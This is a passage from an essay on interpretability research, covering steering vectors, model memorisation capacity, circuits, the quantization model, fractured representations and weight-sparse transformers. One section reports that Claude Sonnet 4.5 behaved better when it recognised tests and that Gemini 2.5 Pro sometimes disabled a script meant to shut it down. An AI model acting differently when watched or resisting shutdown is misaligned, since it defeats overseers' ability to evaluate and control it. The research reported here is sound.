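An accurate score shows only that the direction correlates with the concept, so Zou and colleagues describe further tests. Adding or subtracting the direction tests whether it affects behaviour. Removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Restoring it after the concept has been completely removed tests whether it is sufficient. Their own experiments mainly test correlation and the effects of adding or subtracting the direction.

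Their best-known result concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the answer that the 70-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat rated most probable got 29.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, while choosing the one that scored highest on the truthfulness direction got between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on which texts had supplied the direction. The researchers conclude that the model has a consistent internal concept of truth and often gives answers that depart from it. But asking the model how true each answer was, which needs no access to the activations, raised the score to 59.2%, and for the 13-billion-weight version this worked about as well as the direction. The researchers also used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

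Steering has proved less dependable than early demonstrations suggested. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect of steering can vary substantially with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2026) investigated why, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He made each vector from the average difference between matching and non-matching answers. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed the same way, and where the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. He suggests that steering fails when the model's representation of the behaviour isn't close to a straight line.

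Many of these failures may be fixable. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to which tokens and layers the steering vector was taken from. But anyone using these directions then has to know where in the network the concept is represented, which is the kind of detail that a high-level approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

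Describing a concept as a direction makes a claim about the network's internals. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) says steering rests on the hypothesis that concepts such as honesty correspond to approximately linear directions in activation space. Olah and colleagues proposed much the same about features. Representation engineers and circuit researchers therefore look for similar objects, but disagree about whether one also needs to know which weights produce the direction and which components read it.

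A direction is also not very small. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it consists of 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which is several times the size of Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph. We can describe it briefly only because we use the word "honesty" in place of the numbers, and that label is only as reliable as the evidence that the direction represents honesty.

Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider strong support for their approach. Zou and colleagues go further and call such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

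That conclusion doesn't follow for transformers, because deleting one layer leaves the other layers' contributions to the residual stream in place. A circuit account can also allow for spare components that do the same job.

The worry about edge cases applies here too. One vector for honesty leaves out nearly everything about how a model handles an unusual question, and on some inputs steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Hendrycks and Hiscott would answer that they don't need the vector to explain the model, because engineers can set a safety objective, intervene on the representations and measure whether the model meets the objective. That is a reasonable way to make progress, but the measurements cover only the cases that someone thought to test.

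### How many bits a weight stores

Lillicrap and Kording's premise about incompressible detail can be quantified, because researchers have measured how much arbitrary information a language model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and gave them attributes such as a name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, nearly all chosen at random. They wrote these facts into short English biographies, trained models from scratch on the biographies, and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did.

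Allen-Zhu and Li count about 47.6 bits in each invented person's attributes. The name adds about 7 more when a million people's names are drawn from 160 million possibilities. Models that met each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per weight at their peak, so each person took up roughly 27 weights. With 100 encounters, they stored about 1 bit per weight. These counts exclude the English grammar and phrasing that the models also had to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

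Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a sequence 704, and no rule can shorten them. The researchers measured how many bits the trained model saved when they used it to encode the sequences. As they added training sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 bits per weight for weights stored in 16 bits. Storing the weights in 32 bits raised this only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional data.

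If this figure held for a model that fills a terabyte at 16 bits per weight, far larger than any model tested, that model could contain about 220 gigabytes of information that cannot be compressed. Hendrycks and Hiscott's kilobyte would then be far too small to describe the model completely.

But 220 gigabytes is the capacity, and a model needn't fill it with arbitrary facts. A network trained on random sequences can only memorise them. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less and began to predict new passages better. The model with 8 billion weights could memorise only about 3.6 gigabytes, a two-thousandth of the size of its training text. Most of what it gained from the rest must be regularities that hold across many passages. The memorisation figures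 exclude these regularities by design, so we can't use them to estimate how long a description of the regularities would be.

The capacity also varies with the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied a similar method to two-layer transformers that had to learn random answers to questions, and found a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per weight. They then trained such networks on division modulo a prime number, the counterpart of the modular addition described earlier. For the prime 113, half of the division table contains 6,328 answers. Memorising them as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 weights at 0.785 bits per weight.

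The smallest networks that learned to divide almost perfectly, including on the half of the table they had never seen, were slightly smaller than that. They had therefore found a description shorter than the table, but they still used tens of thousands of weights for a rule that fits on one line. Somewhat larger networks had room to memorise the answers but often learned the rule straight away. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how complicated its computation is, and we can't infer how much there is to explain from Hendrycks and Hiscott's terabyte alone.

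### Facts and the machinery that retrieves them

A telephone directory is almost incompressible, but anyone can understand how to use it. A language model might also be almost incompressible and still be understandable. For the invented biographies, a complete account could be a short description of how the model finds a person's entry and reads out the attribute, followed by a table of 55 million bits for a million people. The table would make up nearly all of the account's length, but we would understand how the model works almost as well without it.

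*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence that facts and skills behave differently in trained models. Li put up to 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, to models of many sizes. The share that a model answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of its number of weights. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones answered no more questions correctly for their size than older ones. By contrast, earlier research found that the model size needed for a given score on reasoning tests halves about every three and a half months. Li concludes that engineers can compress skills but not facts. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and it assumes that the weights can be divided into facts, skills and language. Even if a skill fits into a smaller network, it may be far too complicated for a person to describe.

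Lillicrap and Kording's supporters can build on that last point. The biographies separate neatly into a rule and a table because Allen-Zhu and Li built them that way. What a dog looks like, or when a polite sentence is sarcastic, is neither a fact to look up nor a simple procedure. Such knowledge could consist of thousands of partial regularities, each with exceptions. If so, removing the facts would leave no short mechanism behind.

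Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the opposite hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Measurements of capacity can't decide between these views, because a weight takes up the same space whether it stores part of a general rule or part of an exception. Researchers have to break down a network's computation to find out how much of it follows general rules and how much handles exceptions.

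## The case for finding mechanisms one at a time

Olah and colleagues set out to break down one network, InceptionV1, by hand, studying it neuron by neuron and weight by weight. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They compare the move to this finer level of detail with the arrival of the microscope, which gave biologists cells to study.

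Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks, a format they borrow from Theodor Schwann's 1839 work on cells. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a separate entity and a building block of larger organisms. They have rejected his third, that cells form much as crystals do. Olah and colleagues think a bold claim can be useful even if it turns out to be false. They claim that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

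Circuit research could continue even if different networks turned out not to learn similar features. If every species had its own set of organelles, biologists could still study cells, but they would probably restrict themselves to a few important species. Circuit researchers would likewise have to choose a few important models and start again whenever those models changed. If networks do learn similar features, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. In 2020 the evidence for this was anecdotal, such as curve detectors found in several image classifiers.

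### Reading an algorithm from the weights

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mainly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. The positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The later detector therefore responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it.

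Olah and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They generated images that activated the neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They drew artificial curves, and each neuron fired only near its own orientation. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account, and the result behaved much like the original. This is the most demanding test, because an account that left out an important step would have given them the wrong weights. But they can't explain many of the original's smaller weights, or rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates it.

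Other mechanisms are harder to guess in advance. InceptionV1, which has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, has separate detectors for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The two sets run in parallel through several layers and inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either. The network could instead have detected a head from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Nobody could have worked out which mechanism it used from the training code or the loss curve, which is a good argument for examining the network's internals.

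One description can sometimes cover a whole family of neurons. Curve detectors for different orientations, for example, have roughly the same weights, rotated. Olah and colleagues call such recurring patterns motifs, a term from systems biology. The dog-head circuit contains another motif, in which the network handles two cases separately and then combines them. Olah and colleagues suspect that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, but think researchers first need a solid stock of well-understood circuits.

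Superposition makes it slower to find mechanisms one at a time. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't examine separately.

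### Studying networks as organisms

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as they would study an organism. Programmers choose its architecture, but training determines what the parts do, so nobody has a blueprint of the finished system. Biologists handle this situation by breaking an ability down into simpler functions, looking for the part that performs each one, and interfering with that part to see what changes. They then put the pieces back together to check that they account for the original ability.

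Kästner and Crook contrast this with most research on explainable AI, which develops a separate tool for each situation. One tool, LIME, estimates which features of an input most influenced a particular classification. Others identify which changes to a person's data would have led to a different decision. These tools can be useful, but no number of such explanations is enough to understand how the whole system will respond to an unfamiliar input.

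The main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and a tool that highlighted the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these neurons made the mistake easy to explain and allowed the researchers to predict others like it.

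The example supports looking for mechanisms, but the researchers needed to understand only a few of CLIP's neurons. Kästner and Crook want an account of the whole system because they hope to anticipate unseen failures, and it is hard to know in advance which mechanisms are safe to ignore. They accept that such an account would take far more time and labour than a single tool would. The amount of extra work depends on how many mechanisms there are.

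### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. Each quantum is an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or perform some other basic skill. They make three assumptions. First, a network either has or hasn't learned a given quantum, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Third, the frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

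These assumptions are enough to derive a scaling law. Rank the quanta by how often they help, with k = 1 for the most used. The kth quantum helps on a fraction of predictions

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k, so that the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. After the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

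L_n = a + (b − a) Σ p_k, summed over all k > n

The sum is the share of predictions that depend on something the network hasn't learned yet. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation:

Σ p_k ≈ (1/ζ(1+α)) ∫ k^(−(1+α)) dk = n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α))

with the integral running from n to infinity. The remaining loss, L_n − a, is therefore proportional to n^(−α).

If α = 0.1, which is close to the values researchers measure in language models, doubling the number of quanta learned cuts the remaining loss by about 7% (2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.933). Halving the remaining loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many quanta. The most used quantum helps on about 9% of predictions, and the thousandth on about one in 21,000. A network that has learned the first thousand quanta has about 47% of the removable loss left, and one that has learned the first million has about 24%.

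Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of weights, so a network with N weights learns a number of quanta proportional to N, and its remaining loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a network must see a fixed number, τ, of examples that need a quantum before it learns that quantum. A network trained on D examples therefore learns quanta up to the nth, where D · p_n = τ. This means n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.091 for data and 0.1 for size. They compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies, but those results were too messy to support or refute it.

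They also built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to see whether smooth curves could arise this way. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits in the input indicated which subtask applied, and some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the network learned the frequent subtasks earlier. Averaged over all 500, the loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The exponents didn't always match the theory. For loss against training steps, the measured exponent was about 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29.

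The derivation uses only how often predictions need each quantum. One quantum could store the capital of France and another could be a rule for closing brackets, and replacing either with something different would leave the formula unchanged. Thousands of unrelated mechanisms could therefore produce one simple law in aggregate. Michaud and colleagues write that if the hypothesis is correct, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". Michaud also co-wrote the case for learning mechanics with Simon and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible.

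The ordering of the quanta would save some work. If larger models learn everything smaller ones learn and more, a catalogue of a small model's quanta would remain valid for a larger one. Researchers could also start with the mechanisms the model uses most. But a dangerous behaviour might depend on a rarely needed quantum, which would be near the end of the catalogue.

### Looking for quanta in language models

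Michaud and colleagues next measured the loss of each model in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at a particular model size, as the theory would suggest. More often, it improved at several sizes. They compare this with genetics, where some traits depend on a single gene and others on many. If quanta exist, most tokens seem to depend on several of them, contrary to the simplifying assumption in the derivation.

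To find individual quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and calculated the gradient of the loss for each. If the model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should be similar. They then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Many clusters had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Most contained predictions of only one token, but the model usually predicted it for a common reason. The clusters give examples of the model's skills but don't explain how the model performs them.

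Pythia's loss fell with size at an exponent of about 0.083, so the sizes of the clusters should follow a power law with exponent −1.083. The researchers measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial task, where they knew the correct value was −1.4. That error is nearly twice the gap between the predicted and measured values for Pythia.

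Michaud and colleagues think discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. Language models typically improve gradually, and a smooth process might explain this more simply than many hidden steps. The abrupt drops in loss could also be due to chance. One could check this by training several models of each size from different starting weights and seeing whether the average loss still drops abruptly.

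Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a more basic model of the data, where Michaud and colleagues had assumed one. But its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than finishing one before starting the next. A network would then contain many partly learned mechanisms, and nobody could count exactly how many it had learned.

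### Training as a search for programs

Zach Furman's *Deep Learning as Program Synthesis* (2026) gives a reason to expect mechanisms inside networks. The hypothesis is that training works because it in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. Furman says many researchers share this view but few have written it down in full. The ideal form of such a search is Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s. It includes every program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, but Furman suspects that training finds similar programs in a different way.

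He uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. He compares a network's architecture to a chip that engineers can configure into many circuits, and the trained weights to one configuration.

Part of his argument is mathematical. A photograph may have a million pixels, and a network representing an arbitrary function of that many numbers would need more neurons than there are atoms in the universe. Real networks work with far fewer, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Theorists have also found functions that deep networks can represent with a moderate number of weights but shallow ones can represent only with exponentially many. These tend to be functions you can calculate in steps, each using the result of the last. This fits the idea that networks learn programs, although many of the functions are artificial.

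The hypothesis predicts that an account of a network can save space by describing shared parts once. InceptionV1 uses the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings. But the network combines these parts differently for each of its thousand categories, and a full account has to include the combinations. A program is also "simple" only compared with others that explain the same data. The shortest program that could predict most of what people write might still be millions of lines long.

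Furman argues that networks could be running programs even though most look much messier inside than a program. The argument draws on an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor in an old Atari games machine. They disabled individual transistors and watched what happened to the games, but they couldn't work out how the processor operates. The processor does run programs, but a single transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. A neuron with several unrelated meanings might similarly be a component that a program uses for several tasks.

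This is a fair answer to anyone who takes messiness as proof that there is no program. But it gives no positive reason to think there is one, and if any mess can count as a program in an unknown language, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. Furman concedes that clean and complete results are very rare. He thinks InceptionV1 and the small networks that do modular addition are unusually easy to read, but not necessarily different in kind from other networks.

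He also describes two gaps in the theory. First, nobody has yet defined what it means for a set of weights to contain a particular program. The definition has to depend on the weights, because a memorised table and an algorithm can produce the same outputs. But one can gradually change the weights from those of the table to those of the algorithm, with no obvious point at which the program changes. The same difficulty affects any attempt to count mechanisms. Second, direct searches for short programs take exponential time, and nobody can explain how training, which only takes small steps downhill, could find them so much faster.

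### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Even researchers who think networks contain mechanisms disagree about whether anyone can find them all. Supporters of ambitious interpretability aim to understand networks completely. They compare their approach to inspecting a running program with a debugger, and other approaches to printing a few values and guessing. They also expect that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works on current ones. They can point to progress, since researchers now find far smaller circuits in weight-sparse transformers than they found in ordinary ones a few years ago.

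Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to share this aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave it up. Nanda and colleagues write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", although they can't rule out that it would succeed with enough time and investment. According to a summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, the more modest target of identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, should be enough to help if other safety methods fill the gaps.

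The team's work on sparse autoencoders during much of 2024 contributed to the change. They judged progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but they didn't know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be good enough for a given purpose. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

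Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers test their work on a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for the one they care about. In their leading example, Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a single steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, without cataloguing its mechanisms, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

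In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded, without needing to examine its activations, that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

These cases are good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. In both, though, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, while ambitious researchers also hope to discover problems that nobody suspects. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes a position close to the pragmatic one and proposes judging explanations partly by what they enable people to do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such standards favour the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of effort, and if each method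 has to beat easier ones that ignore the internals, researchers will end up pursuing whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

Some of the disagreement depends on what would count as a complete account. No one could keep every detail of a large model in mind, so a supporter of the ambitious programme could ask only that people be able to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. But being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, which is difficult in practice, partly because other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. The supporter could settle for answers that are very probably right. The two camps would then differ mainly in how much certainty they want and how much work they are willing to do to get it.

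### Who would do the work

The catalogue may be too long for people to write. At one quantum per working day, a researcher would need about 4,000 years to explain a network with a million quanta. If α is 0.1, a network with half as much remaining loss would have about a billion quanta, which would take about four million years.

AI systems could do most of the work of finding mechanisms one at a time. Many copies of a system could work on different mechanisms at once and test their explanations automatically, by predicting what an edit to the weights will do and then making the edit. Researchers have already automated parts of the process, such as clustering a model's predictions and tracing some of the circuits in Claude. Michaud and colleagues imagine that people could eventually translate the quanta into something like computer code, which they could study and even run in place of the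 network.

Lillicrap and Kording would presumably answer that people can't understand a catalogue they can't read in full. But an engineer worried about one behaviour could look up the relevant entries, as a doctor does with an anatomy textbook. The catalogue's reliability is a bigger problem. People could check a random sample of entries, but they would probably miss a rare error, and testing the mechanisms the AI systems had described wouldn't reveal any they had left out.

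Interactions between mechanisms could also make the plan fail. A million mechanisms form about 500 billion pairs. If the mechanisms in most pairs hardly affect each other, AI systems can explain them separately and combine the results. If many pairs interact strongly, even a correct entry for every mechanism would leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

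## The case that training decides how orderly a network is

How strongly a network's mechanisms interact may depend on how people train it. On this view, neural networks are not inherently orderly or disorderly. Two networks can give the same output for every input even though the internal workings of one have a short description and those of the other a long one. The question of whether trained networks are orderly would then have no single answer, just as some computer programs are well written and others are not.

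The main support comes from two different experiments. Researchers studied small picture-drawing networks that visitors to a website had bred, and OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture. Unlike a modern image generator, each network can draw only one picture, which shows its output for every possible input.

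The same method works for the neurons inside the network. A neuron has one activation for each pixel, so a researcher can draw its activations as a picture too, with one colour for low values and another for high ones. The picture shows how the neuron responds to every input. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

A single neuron can make a picture symmetric. If it computes a bell curve such as e^(−x²), its activation is the same at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, and any neuron whose only input is that neuron will also be symmetric. But a network could also draw the left half of a face with some neurons and the right half with others, and the picture could look the same.

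One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a network, and chose one or more as parents. The program then made random changes to the parents' networks to produce the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

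To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved one in ordinary layers that perform the same calculation. They then replaced its weights with random numbers and trained the network by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The resulting skull looks identical to the evolved network's.

The networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape and to its eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 neurons produce distinct pictures, and the rest just carry these forward. The trained network has many more distinct pictures, which form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

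Kumar and colleagues also did weight sweeps, in which they moved one weight through a range of values, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved skull, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The published examples show each network at its best, but the researchers also released the full set.

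They call a representation fractured if the network stores the same information in several disconnected pieces, each used in different circumstances, when one would be enough. The two halves of the trained skull are an example. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a portrait also changes the leaves in the background. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults. Their ideal is a "unified factored" representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps different concepts independent.

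The networks' unusual mixture of neurons doesn't seem to cause the disorder, because networks with only the common kind, which replaces negative totals with zero, were disordered too. The trained network could still be orderly if its features are combinations of neurons. To test this, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions in which each layer's activations vary, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still showed signs of fracture.

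A description of the evolved network can explain how it draws one side of the skull and add that the other side is a mirror image, apart from a few small differences. The trained network draws the two sides with separate computations that happen to agree, so a description has to cover both.

### From one picture to a language model

The skulls are good evidence that the same behaviour can come from very different internals, but much weaker evidence about large models, partly because people guided the search. Visitors to Picbreeder saw the effects of random changes in every generation, so a network whose weights had sensible effects was more likely to have descendants. The weight sweeps measure much the same property, whether changing a weight has a sensible effect. Gradient descent's only objective was to match the pixel colours, which did not reward that property.

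The two searches also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The evolved network's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. The evolved network also has far fewer connections. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the lack of a target was important. When they used the same kind of evolution but made a Picbreeder picture the explicit goal, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. For a more direct comparison, Kumar and colleagues tried three times to train the evolved skull network's own sparse architecture with gradient descent, but training got stuck each time and never reproduced the picture.

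A network that draws only one picture also gains little from general rules. It is trained on every pixel, and it can get them all right without using the fact that skulls are symmetric. If a network had to draw millions of skulls, learning the symmetry once might be much easier than learning each skull separately. Kumar and colleagues, who leave the experiment to others, accept that more data might have this effect but say that it might also just produce more fractured networks with lower loss.

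They still see reasons to worry about language models. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, but a language model sees both from the start of training. It may therefore learn makeshift arithmetic for calculus problems before it has a general method, and never merge the two. As evidence, they asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered ten every time.

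GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that it seems to have learned a unified procedure, but they also point out that a model could answer every such question correctly and remain fractured inside. The skull shows that this can happen, so behaviour alone can't confirm or refute the hypothesis. Even GPT-3's mistake isn't proof of fracture, because the model could have used one procedure for addition and misread the numbers when they came with animals. To find out, researchers would have to compare the circuits it used for the two questions.

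The later paper *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks at whether the difference has practical consequences. It trains networks on alternating tasks and argues that orderly ones forget less of what they learned before. The networks include a simple one with symmetry built in by hand and some from Picbreeder. One objection is that the new pictures are so closely related to the Picbreeder originals that training could switch between them by moving a single weight back and forth, but the paper reports that this doesn't happen. If the paper's argument is right, the order inside a network affects how well it learns as well as how easily people can study it. But these networks are small, and the lack of a general method for making orderly ones limits such tests.

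### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran an experiment closer to language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each update, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The researchers started with ordinary dense networks and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during the first half of training. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

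A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries, or channels, of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels or neurons. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. Their method, pruning, gives every node a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. A second round of training adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.

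One of the circuits closes strings. Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes joined by 9 nonzero weights, and it works in two steps:

1. An early MLP layer has two relevant neurons. One is positive on either kind of opening mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
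2. A later attention head looks back from the last token. It uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

An attention head multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key), then divides its attention among the earlier tokens in proportion to e raised to each product. If the product is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, the mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 88% of the attention. If the copied value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head adds about +0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines the answer.

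Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation, which means disabling parts of the model. The model could still do a task when they disabled everything outside that task's circuit, but its performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections between nodes as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text.

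They studied only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training text. The circuit therefore fully explains how the model does one task, but not everything that the parts involved do.

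### What the order costs

Making a model of a given total size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more places to put those weights. But a description of the model must also record their positions, which takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11 if one in 1,000 is.

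Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Computer chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they lose most of their speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Better software would help, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also had difficulty growing the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

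### Whether pruning finds the real circuits

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the circuits often worked differently from the full models.

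In one test, Drori changed a task about pronouns into nonsense, so that the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version. Switching off enough nodes can apparently create an ability as well as reveal an existing one.

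Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori then tried sentences in which both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these, so it couldn't have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs produced circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits relied on the second name and failed on the same-gender sentences.

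Drori set disabled nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The post attributes the problem to the pruning method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. A commenter suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which supposedly irrelevant nodes to disable. Until someone repeats the comparison with a method like this, the 16-fold difference only measures how few connections can do a task, and it may not hold for the mechanisms the models really use.

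### An explanation for each weight

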